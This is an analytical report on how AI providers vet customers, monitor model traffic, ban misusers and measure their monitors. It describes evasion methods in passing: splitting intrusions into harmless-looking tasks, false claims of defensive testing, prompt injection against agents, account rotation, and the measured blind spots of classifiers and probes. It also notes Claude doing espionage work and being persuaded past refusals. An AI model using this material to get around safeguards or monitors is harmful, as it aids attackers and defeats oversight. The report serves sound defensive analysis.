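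Some outside customers can benefit from the models through approved security companies. OpenAI announced in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that partners including Accenture, IBM, PwC and CrowdStrike can use the models in their products and services. The partner keeps access to the model and agrees the limits of the work with its client. For the network audit, this works better than checking the consultant alone because the partner knows the client and can confirm that the client owns the network, although OpenAI still has to trust the partner to check.

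### Where a customer lives and who owns it

Anthropic restricts access by region and ownership. Its list of supported regions leaves out Russia and China, and the rules have been in place since 2025, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). The rules exclude people in an unsupported region and companies registered in or controlled from one. An employee of a Russian company can't use Claude even when working in a supported country. Google also limits its Gemini API to adult developers in listed countries.

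The closest export-control rule came from the US Commerce Department in September 2025. Until then, restrictions on a company on the department's Entity List generally didn't cover its unlisted subsidiaries, so a subsidiary could buy what its parent couldn't. Under the new affiliates rule, sellers would need the same licence to supply any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties.

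Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, explains how to add up the stakes. If two listed companies own 35 and 15 per cent of a third company, the rule covers the third because their combined stake is 50 per cent. If the third company owns half of a fourth, the rule covers the fourth too, even though the two listed companies indirectly own only 25 per cent of it.

| | Anthropic's ownership rule | Commerce's affiliates rule |
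|---|---|---|
| Owners who count | People and organisations in unsupported regions | Parties on certain US government lists |
| Threshold | A majority stake, or control | A combined stake of 50 per cent or more |
| Company outside China, half owned by a listed Chinese company | Excluded if the Chinese side controls it | Seller needs a licence |
| Company controlled from China through a 30 per cent stake | Excluded | Not covered automatically, but a warning sign if the owner is listed |
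| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Suspended |

The affiliates rule was in force for only about six weeks before the United States suspended it on 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China. The suspension was due to end a year later, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it through 10 January 2027. So there is almost no record of how well exporters could apply the rule. According to Kharon, an affiliate that buys goods as a front for a listed company during the suspension probably still breaks the law.

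Under the rule, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer has to find out the size of the stake, and must get a licence if it can't. An AI provider with the same doubt usually has no government body to ask for a decision, so it has to accept the customer, refuse it or keep requesting documents. Governments have occasionally approved a model's customers themselves.

Neither ownership rule would necessarily have stopped the Sophgo order. If Huawei owned no part of Sophgo and didn't control it, a check of Sophgo's shareholders would have found nothing wrong, even with genuine documents.

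### Bans after showing a passport

Anthropic began introducing identity checks in April 2026. Users may have to provide a government ID and a selfie, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region can lead to a check.

In October, several Russian citizens living abroad said they had lost their accounts after completing verification. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) described a man living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. He said Anthropic charged him for his subscription and, two days later, blocked him immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar problems. One published a letter in which Anthropic's security team referred to "a large number of signals" of policy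 violations but didn't say what they were.

Some users with Chinese passports said they passed the identity checks and kept their accounts, while others said they passed and later lost access. Anthropic's regional policy doesn't mention citizenship. The company says it uses verification for security and compliance, but it had not publicly addressed these complaints by the end of October, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026).

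These accounts don't establish that Anthropic bans people by nationality. Users who lose access are more likely to post about it than those who pass, and the blocked users may have had something else in common, such as using a VPN, which hides a user's location. But a passport is poor evidence of where someone lives, and if Anthropic relies on it when a user has no foreign residence permit, it will exclude people its published rules allow. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how many people it checks and rejects, and on what grounds, but it had released no totals by 12 November.

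### The price of checking everyone

OpenAI argues that vetting lets it give honest customers more help. A provider that can't distinguish a consultant from an intruder has to refuse both or serve both. Vetting allows it to keep strict safeguards for the public and relax them for people it has checked. OpenAI also says attackers are getting faster while too many defenders lack access to the best models, so refusing everyone would harm defenders too.

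Critics object to the personal data customers have to hand over. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained of being denied access after submitting a government ID and passing the check, with no explanation or chance to try again. This is only one complaint, but vetting does put customers' privacy at risk. A leaked passport scan or face image can remain useful to a fraudster for years because it can't be replaced as easily as a password.

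The rules also favour large companies. Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) is one of Red's main purposes, but a freelance security tester can apply for Blue and not Red, while larger competitors can get the specialist models. Blue customers also get only standard safeguards on several newer general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, so a small firm may have to wait for help that a Red customer already has. Foreign researchers may find it even harder to gain access if they lack an accepted document or work for a company in an unsupported region.

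Even an accurate check can reject far more honest people than dangerous ones. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply for access and ten of them intend to misuse it. A check stops nine of the ten but also rejects 5 per cent of the honest applicants, or about 500 people, so about 98 per cent of its rejections are mistakes.

Vetting could still be worthwhile for a model that can find and exploit serious weaknesses with little human help, but it would be much harder to justify for an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI limits the burden by applying its strictest requirements to customers who want its most dangerous models. Anthropic's regional rules apply to Claude as a whole, so a mistake can lock someone out of a tool they use for everyday work. A working appeals process would reduce the harm in both cases, provided the reviewer tells the applicant what was wrong.

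The benefits are harder to measure because neither company has published how many attacks its vetting has prevented. Vetting probably helps most by making suspension effective, because a banned customer needs another person's ID and perhaps a new hardware key to return. Vetting also gives investigators a name to start with, if the documents were genuine.

### After approval

A customer who is honest when vetted can misuse access later. In December 2025, two American security professionals pleaded guilty in connection with ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. One had managed responses to break-ins, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. Both would probably have passed a check of their identity, employer and experience. They might also have requested access for a legitimate reason and changed their plans later.

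Someone other than the approved customer may also be using the account, since dozens of employees' harnesses may send requests through one approved project. OpenAI lets companies limit which staff and projects can use Daybreak, but it relies on them to update those settings when someone changes jobs or leaves.

A vetted customer who uses an agent harness may not control what the agent does. Someone can hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, a technique known as prompt injection. If the agent follows them during an approved consultant's audit, it could attack a system the consultant never chose. The consultant would have passed every identity check honestly, and the requests would come from the approved account and network.

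OpenAI continues to monitor approved customers' traffic for suspicious security work and can temporarily withdraw their access.

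## What providers' misuse reports show

Providers explain how they monitor traffic in documentation for developers, and describe some of the people they have caught in reports on misuse.

### From a flagged request to a ban

A large provider can't have people read every request, so it first uses automated classifiers to sort text into categories such as "ordinary" or "possible attack". OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, alongside human review. Providers also combine the results across each account, because fifty suspicious requests in an afternoon are much stronger evidence of misuse than one. If an account looks suspicious, the provider may warn the customer, limit their access or ban them.

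OpenAI applies extra checks to API models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity risk. Suppose the consultant from the earlier examples runs the network audit through an integrator's security product, which has 400 users. If suspicious traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily suspend access to the model, and the harness receives an error code instead of an answer.

If the integrator attaches safety identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the consultant, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may cut off all 400 users. A customer can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI is still calibrating these checks and admits that they will sometimes flag legitimate work, so an integrator that doesn't use identifiers could lose its whole service because of one honest audit.

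OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a slower procedure for GPT-5, an earlier model. An organisation that repeatedly reaches a high risk threshold gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI ends its access to the model. When OpenAI is highly confident that one user has broken the rules, it can block that person's identifier instead. OpenAI said that at the time it could not unblock an individual identifier, so it could not reverse a mistaken block. Blocking also relies on the developer to keep blocked users out, because someone who opens a second account with a new identifier looks like a new user to OpenAI.

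A week's warning gives an honest company time to find the employee or customer responsible, but some attacks are over much sooner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a break-in where attackers started with one stolen developer token and took full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

### What the provider can read on each sales channel

When customers use its API directly, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention.

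Without those logs, a reviewer can't check what the consultant did earlier. For these customers, OpenAI therefore supplements its usual measures by blocking individual requests, and it can do so partway through an answer. This may stop a plainly dangerous request, but it is less effective against a task whose steps each look harmless.

Anthropic and OpenAI have dealt with this problem differently. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two of its strongest models. OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends the company a narrow safety signal while preserving zero data retention. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September 2026, according to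 its *Our commitment to zero data retention*.

OpenAI's approach exposes less of the customer's work, which matters to a law firm or hospital. But a signal is harder to check without the underlying text. If the system flags the consultant, OpenAI may have to ask the consultant for the evidence, and an intruder would refuse or fabricate it. Anthropic's approach lets investigators check for themselves, but it creates a store of confidential data that someone could steal or misuse.

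Cloud companies add another set of rules. Google treats customers differently depending on the model and their contract, as the table shows. A Master Agreement is a separate contract with Google Cloud that mainly larger customers have.

| Models on Google Cloud | Customer on the standard online terms | Customer with a Master Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Most Google models | Google may log prompts after its classifiers find suspicious activity, keep them for up to 90 days and have staff read them | Exempt from this logging by default |
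| Google's designated frontier models | Google may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and staff may read flagged prompts | The same logging, but no human review by default |
| Other companies' models designated "Advanced AI" | Google logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and staff may read flagged prompts | The same, unless the model's provider approves zero data retention |

The frontier category covers only one model so far, a version of Gemini 4 with looser limits on security work. Google therefore watches some of its rivals' models more closely than most of its own. For the "Advanced AI" models, both Google and the model's provider check the logs automatically. Customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must also let Google share their data with Anthropic.

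Most use of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models falls outside these stricter rules, although nearly all the misuse Anthropic has disclosed involved Opus, Sonnet or the smaller Haiku. Anthropic has reason to concentrate on its most capable models because they could do the most damage. But an intruder may not need the most capable model, and could prefer an older one that fewer people are watching.

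### The main disclosed cases

Most of what outsiders know about actual misuse comes from the providers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying its models. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) covered a set of bans in October 2026. The table adds two cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

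| Case | Accounts | Duration | How the provider found it | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, 2025 | Number not published | Start not published; investigation and bans took ten days | Sustained activity triggered detection | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets |
| Copying by three laboratories, disclosed February 2026 | About 24,000 | Not published | Patterns across accounts, with some help from other companies | More than 16 million exchanges with Claude |
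| Attacks on European political groups, 2026 | Stolen customers' keys | A month | Not published | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Deceptive dating apps, 2026 | Number not published | At least two weeks | Not published | Conversations with at least 25,000 people |
| Russian and Iranian influence operations, banned October 2026 | Groups that appeared to be in Russia and Iran | Iranian articles appeared over about 15 months | The Russians' own work reports helped expose them | Nearly 100 Iranian articles; Russian claims that drew official denials |

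In all five cases, some harm or unauthorised use happened before the ban. That is partly inevitable, because a provider that blocks the first bad request has little to report. The table therefore can't show how often monitoring stops misuse early.

### A spying campaign inside Claude Code

Anthropic attributed the 2025 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators built their own framework around Claude Code and connected it mostly to ordinary open-source security tools. The framework divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and assigned them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms conducting defensive tests.

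Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The human operators chose targets and approved major steps, such as the move from scanning to attack and the choice of data to take. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It hasn't published when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long the operators worked unnoticed.

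This case suggests that third-party harnesses aren't the main obstacle to enforcement. Anthropic can see more of the work done in its own Claude Code, which probably helped its investigators reconstruct the campaign in such detail. But this didn't make it easier to disprove the operators' false claim that they were doing defensive testing. If they had used an open harness, Anthropic might have found them later or understood less of what they had done.

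### Laboratories copying Claude

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to distill Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

A single request in such a campaign may be innocuous. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might send. In this case, the purpose is visible only to someone who can compare many accounts and see that hundreds of them are sending tens of thousands of variations in coordination, all aimed at the same ability.

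Anthropic linked the accounts to particular laboratories through network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

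None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic competes with them and hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its attributions. Still, Anthropic can measure the volume of traffic and the number of accounts directly, so those figures deserve more confidence than its claims about who ordered the work.

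By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts. With the totals it gave for Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi, the figure comes to about 190 million, roughly 12 times what it had reported in February. The laboratories may have copied more, but the two reports don't establish how much more, because they cover different companies and periods and Anthropic may have become better at detecting copying.

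Anthropic accused Moonshot, which sells its own Kimi models, of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 false accounts to do this. Its customers had no reason to read Anthropic's usage policy because they didn't know they were using Claude. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. Anthropic could see the footage analysis, but it couldn't learn anything reliable about the customer from the account that sent the requests.

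### Influence operations that documented themselves

The Russian operation that OpenAI banned in October 2026 used a front called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Antoniuk reported that it recruited local researchers who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. They concealed their location to get around OpenAI's regional limits.

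NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that the operators appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for unnamed superiors. In one report, they claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet had covered such an event at one school, and a Polish member of the European Parliament later responded to the story. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, said using AI as a shortcut had helped get the operators caught.

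In these progress reports, the operators stated the purpose of their work, which OpenAI could rarely infer from a single article or social media post. But the operators had a reason to impress their bosses, and OpenAI found that they sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. It therefore needed outside evidence to judge their impact.

The Iranian operators, by contrast, mainly used ChatGPT to produce material for publication. They invented seven journalists and pitched long articles to small and medium-sized outlets. OpenAI found nearly 100 published or republished articles, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. It thought the work resembled a commercial influence service but couldn't identify who was behind it.

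Other people have exposed themselves in similar ways. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how the group tried to avoid detection. In a separate Iranian case, Anthropic found that users who had hidden their location repeatedly named their employers and roles in conversation. Published cases probably overrepresent such people relative to those who kept their plans to themselves, so readers could easily overestimate how well providers recognise purpose.

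### When the purpose stays outside the conversation

In the dating-app case, the user revealed less. A studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 false personas across over 20 apps, while advertising the service as fully human. Anthropic found that the instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion service. Neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible in any single exchange. The same messages could have been harmless in an app that told its users they were talking to an AI.

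An export-control case in the same report posed a similar problem. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for European goods with both civilian and military uses, and for suppliers of them in China and Hong Kong. Anthropic noted that each request, whether a price enquiry, a tender document or a search for suppliers, seemed mundane. However, the manager also had Claude help write internal briefings that openly described the plan as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic could therefore see documents that contradicted the buyer's declaration, which is what an export officer would normally see. If the manager had written the briefings elsewhere, Anthropic would have had much less evidence.

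Stolen keys make misuse hard to detect for a different reason. The person who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in 2026 took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Their requests were mixed with those of the keys' rightful owners, so they appeared to Anthropic to come from legitimate customers. Vetting those customers more carefully would not have helped. Blocking the keys stops the attacker only until they find others, and may also interrupt the owner's business.

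In biology, even a complete transcript may not show what the work is for. Anthropic described scientists who used Claude for work on toxins that could lead to either painkillers or weapons, and did not claim that they intended harm. It concluded that classifiers alone could not allow the beneficial work while blocking the harmful work, and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to trusted users.

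### After the ban

Providers seldom report publicly what happens after they ban someone, but the few cases they have described suggest that banned users often return. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a funding application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the application to a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported regions access to Claude and used a service with zero data retention. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform through subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

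According to Anthropic, Alibaba moved its traffic even more easily because it already had a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 accounts to produce false political news.

OpenAI has also seen operations return after it disrupted them. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes five banned accounts whose output appeared on websites and social media belonging to two operations that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that another operation, probably Russian, returned and also seemed to be preparing prompts for other companies' models.

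A banned user can switch to another provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use different models at different stages of one operation. Anthropic saw Zhipu give up trying to copy Fable's security skills and turn to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's protections made it harder to copy, but some of the effort moved to other models.

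Some bans came after the user already had what they needed. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models in the customer's buildings, so Anthropic's ban interrupted further engineering but left the platform working.

Bans still help, because someone who has to replace accounts, rebuild software and hide their identity again has less time for the work itself. In Anthropic's account of a bird flu researcher outside the United States, classifiers also confined the sensitive requests to weaker Claude models, which mostly provided clerical help. Anthropic estimated that the benefit to the researcher was limited, but it could not observe the laboratory.

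### What the published cases leave out

Anthropic states that it chose the more than 40 cases in its report because they were notable or novel, not because they were typical. This is sensible for warning other companies about new threats, but the number of cases depends on what Anthropic chose to publish, so it can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

The reports also don't estimate how much misuse the providers missed. Anthropic came closest to a systematic count when it searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This gives some idea of the mix of harmless and worrying work, but only among users Anthropic had connected with those institutions.

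Only one disclosed misuse case, which involved distillation, used Fable or the Mythos models. Anthropic's stricter safeguards are a plausible reason. There were also fewer chances to misuse the newest models, because they had been available for less time and Mythos 5 was not open to the general public. Without usage figures for each model, it's impossible to separate these explanations.

Publishing such cases serves the providers' interests as well as the public's. It can show that their monitoring works and support their arguments for keeping customers' data or restricting Chinese competitors. WDBO noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it released its September report. But the report also contains unflattering details that would be hard to explain as advertising, such as users who persuaded Claude to do work it had first refused.

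When OpenAI published a report on influence operations in 2024, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University warned against reading too much into it, according to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*. That caution still applies to claims that AI-assisted influence rarely reaches many people, because providers can see a campaign being written but depend on other platforms and journalists to learn what happened afterwards.

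### What outside access and reporting duties would add

Outsiders already help providers find misuse. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence cases in its September report through its own investigations and attributed the other two to outside tips. One tip came from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The other came from OpenAI, about people who had returned to its platform after a ban, and led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya.

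If providers gave researchers their full lists of cases in confidence, the researchers could use the overlap to help estimate how many operations nobody had found. In a hypothetical example, two providers look for operations that use both companies' models. One finds 40 and the other finds 30, with 10 on both lists. The second provider has found a quarter of the first provider's cases. If it finds other operations at the same rate, its 30 cases are a quarter of the total, which would be about 120. Together the two have found 60, so about 60 remain undetected.

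The estimate depends on the providers working independently and on all operations being equally easy to find. If both providers mainly catch careless users, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Tips between companies would have the same effect unless researchers removed those cases first. No provider now gives a figure, so even a rough one would be an improvement.

The random sampling suggested earlier for audits of integrators would also help here, if researchers included accounts that the classifiers had never flagged. Customers would reasonably object to strangers reading their work, so the researchers might need to work on the provider's premises and publish only totals. They could review only the text that the provider had kept.

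A legal duty to report misuse would make providers' results easier to compare. Providers must already report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps images flagged for it even when a customer has zero data retention. That duty works partly because reviewers can usually recognise the material by looking at it. For misuse that depends on the user's purpose, a reporting duty would need a narrower trigger, such as a confirmed break-in or a ban for weapons work.

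For each serious case, a provider could report when the violation began, when it first triggered an alert, when the provider acted and whether the same people returned within 90 days. It could break the totals down by sales channel, which would show whether cloud customers and those with zero data retention escape notice more often. It should also report how many bans it reversed on appeal, because otherwise the easiest way to look vigilant would be to ban more people.

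A duty that covered only known misuse could give providers a reason to monitor less closely. Regulators could treat wilful avoidance of the facts as evidence of knowledge, as export law does. Or they could require every large provider to review a minimum random sample, so that a company with poor monitoring couldn't report a clean record just because it had found nothing.

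## What experiments show about inferring purpose from model traffic

Providers can't tell how much misuse they miss, because nobody knows how much their live traffic contains. Researchers instead build test traffic from labeled attacks and harmless requests, so they can count how many attacks a monitor catches and how often it flags harmless ones.

Published monitors are much better at recognising forbidden content in a single exchange, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, than at recognising that dozens of ordinary-looking requests serve a forbidden purpose. This is a problem for end-use restrictions, which usually depend on purpose.

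### Forbidden content in a single exchange

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed tests of content monitoring. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its first system, in which one classifier checked each prompt and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. It then paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, ways of phrasing a request that get past a model's safeguards. They found one that worked across many forbidden questions. Anthropic reports that these classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

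Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a successor that reads each answer together with its question. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal calculations, checks every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent to a larger classifier. This system costs 3.5 per cent as much to run as the earlier one, so it probably adds about 1 per cent to the cost of running the model.

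Anthropic's testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of them that were at least half as good as an unprotected model's. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one such attack, and none that worked on all eight questions. The first system had 13 high-risk failures in 695,000 attempts.

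The new system looks stronger, but testers found only one failure in 198,000 attempts, which is too few to measure the improvement precisely. At the first system's failure rate, they would have expected to find about four. If each attempt were independent, they would have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none at that rate. Experts working outside the paid programme also broke an intermediate version with substantial effort and automated tools.

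In a separate test on about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier attack attempts, the best probe by itself missed about 1.4 per cent of attacks. That is impressive for a method that needs so little compute, but the test doesn't show how well the probe would work against attackers who adapt to it.

Anthropic also ran the full successor system silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic in December 2025 and found that it would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries. The low rate is reassuring for customers, but it doesn't measure how many of the refused queries were harmful or how many harmful ones the system missed.

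Cybersecurity is harder to monitor because harmless requests look much like attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general Google model, with a probe that costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

| Test material | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
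| Harmless short security requests wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Harmless longer security conversations wrongly flagged | 19.7% | 11.5% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks developed over a conversation missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks disguised by another AI model missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |

Results were slightly better when the probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8 per cent to Flash, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since used what it learned to deploy probes in Gemini. But even on short attack requests that security experts had selected and labelled, both monitors missed about one in twelve.

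### Linking requests to find a purpose

Splitting a task across requests, accounts or models weakens monitoring because each part contains less evidence. Researchers have therefore tried giving monitors a user's earlier requests as well as the current one.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, had a language model judge up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts together. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one, where guessing would score 0.50. The score rose from 0.71 when the model judged single prompts to 0.86 when it judged each user's prompts together. False alarms increased sharply when harmful prompts made up a smaller share of a user's traffic.

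*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks what users have obtained and ignores their stated intentions. Experts first list the components that a particular kind of attack requires. A language model then checks the answers in each session for those components and adds any it finds to the account's record. Magnet flags the account once its record contains enough of them.

In a test with 336 scenarios, a monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6 per cent of attacks, while Magnet caught 75.0 per cent. About 95 per cent of the cases each monitor flagged were real attacks. The attacks covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and incendiary devices. Magnet also can't detect an attack the experts haven't listed.

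Giving a monitor more text doesn't always help it detect attacks. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave one monitor a complete log of the prompts and had another judge each session separately. Both caught about half as many attacks on a test set designed so that the harm was visible only across sessions as they did on a general test set. The complete log fit within the model's context window, so missing text can't explain that monitor's drop. A monitor that kept only the 50 most relevant fragments did better on both sets. Each set had only 54 scenarios. All the monitors used Claude models, so other models might do better with the full log.

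These three methods work best when all of a person's requests share an identifier. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to catch people who use several accounts. The monitor scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from any account. If a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together.

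The researchers hid attacks among harmless coding and web-browsing conversations in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each attack conversation, the new monitor caught 81 to 87 per cent of attack campaigns and wrongly flagged 2.4 to 3.1 per cent of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75 per cent with a similar number of false alarms. When the ratio was a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 66 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent, and the standard one caught 55 per cent.

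A campaign counted as caught if the monitor blocked even one of its harmful requests, so the attacker might have got something useful by then. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because testers reused variations of the same attack under new user names. This could help providers recognise banned users who come back, as many of those in the misuse reports did.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

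When misuse is rare, monitoring can flag mostly innocent accounts, as customer vetting can, but on a larger scale. Suppose 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts misuse its model, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other 999,900. It would flag about 5,095 accounts, of which only 95, or less than 2 per cent, had misused the model.

Human reviewers can correct many of the mistakes. At 20 minutes per flagged account, the review would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a month's work for eleven people. If reviewers confirm 90 per cent of the guilty accounts and clear 98 per cent of the innocent ones, the provider would act against about 86 guilty accounts and 100 innocent ones, so nearly half would be guilty.

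The provider could also monitor for something narrower, such as working ransomware rather than any suspicious security work. Suppose 40 of the 100 guilty accounts fall into this category, and the narrower monitor still catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of the others.

| Method | Guilty accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad monitor | 95 | 5,000 | 2% |
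| Broad monitor and human review | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Narrow monitor | 38 | 100 | 28% |
| Narrow monitor and human review | 34 | 2 | 94% |

The narrow monitor with human review falsely flags few accounts but misses 66 of the 100 guilty ones. A provider might accept that miss rate when deciding whom to ban, and use the broad monitor for milder measures, such as asking customers to explain their work.

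Test results can look much better than live performance because attacks make up a much larger share of test sets than of live traffic. Magnet's test set was balanced, which suggests that about half the scenarios were attacks. If so, the results imply that Magnet wrongly flagged 3 to 4 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would flag more than 30,000 innocent accounts in the example above, along with 75 guilty ones.

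*PreAct-Bench* (2026) corrects for this by calculating how reliable a monitor's warnings would be if 8 per cent of cases were malicious, which is 800 times the rate in the example above. Even at that rate, none of the models it tested gave reliable warnings while missing few enough malicious cases for real use.

False alarms also add up for frequent users. The test with a hundred harmless conversations per attack conversation had a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent. At that rate, someone with 50 harmless conversations a month would have about a 52 per cent chance of at least one false alarm that month, if false alarms were independent of each other. They probably affect people whose normal work resembles an attack more often, so most users would see fewer of them and security testers many more.

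### When an authorised test looks like an attack

The consultant and the intruder in the network audit may send exactly the same requests. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why a monitor can't then tell them apart:

odds of an attack after reading = odds before reading × (chance that an attacker sends this text ÷ chance that an authorised tester sends it)

If intruders and legitimate users are equally likely to send the text, reading it doesn't change the probability that the sender is an intruder. Suppose 1 per cent of the accounts doing this work belong to intruders. Whether the monitor flags all of the accounts or a random sample, about 1 per cent of those it flags will belong to intruders.

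Intruders sometimes reveal their purpose, for example by asking which stolen files would be worth the most. Other clues are weaker. If intruders were five times as likely as authorised testers to ask how to delete logs, such a request would raise the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to only about 5 per cent. The real ratio could be lower than five, because some authorised tests include hiding from the client's security team.

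Focusing on accounts that do security work, where misuse is more common, doesn't solve the problem, because false alarms are more common there too. Suppose 10,000 of the million accounts do such work, including 80 of the 100 guilty ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14 per cent of harmless short security requests in Google's test. Even if the provider judged each account on a single request, Flash would flag about 1,400 innocent accounts and 73 guilty ones, so only 5 per cent of those flagged would be guilty.

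Human reviewers face the same ambiguity. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) asked people about seven requests that could have been harmless or malicious. For the one about a cyberattack, 35 per cent were inclined to refuse and 42 per cent were neutral or unsure. The earlier example assumed that reviewers would clear 98 per cent of innocent accounts, which is unlikely if they see only a request like this.

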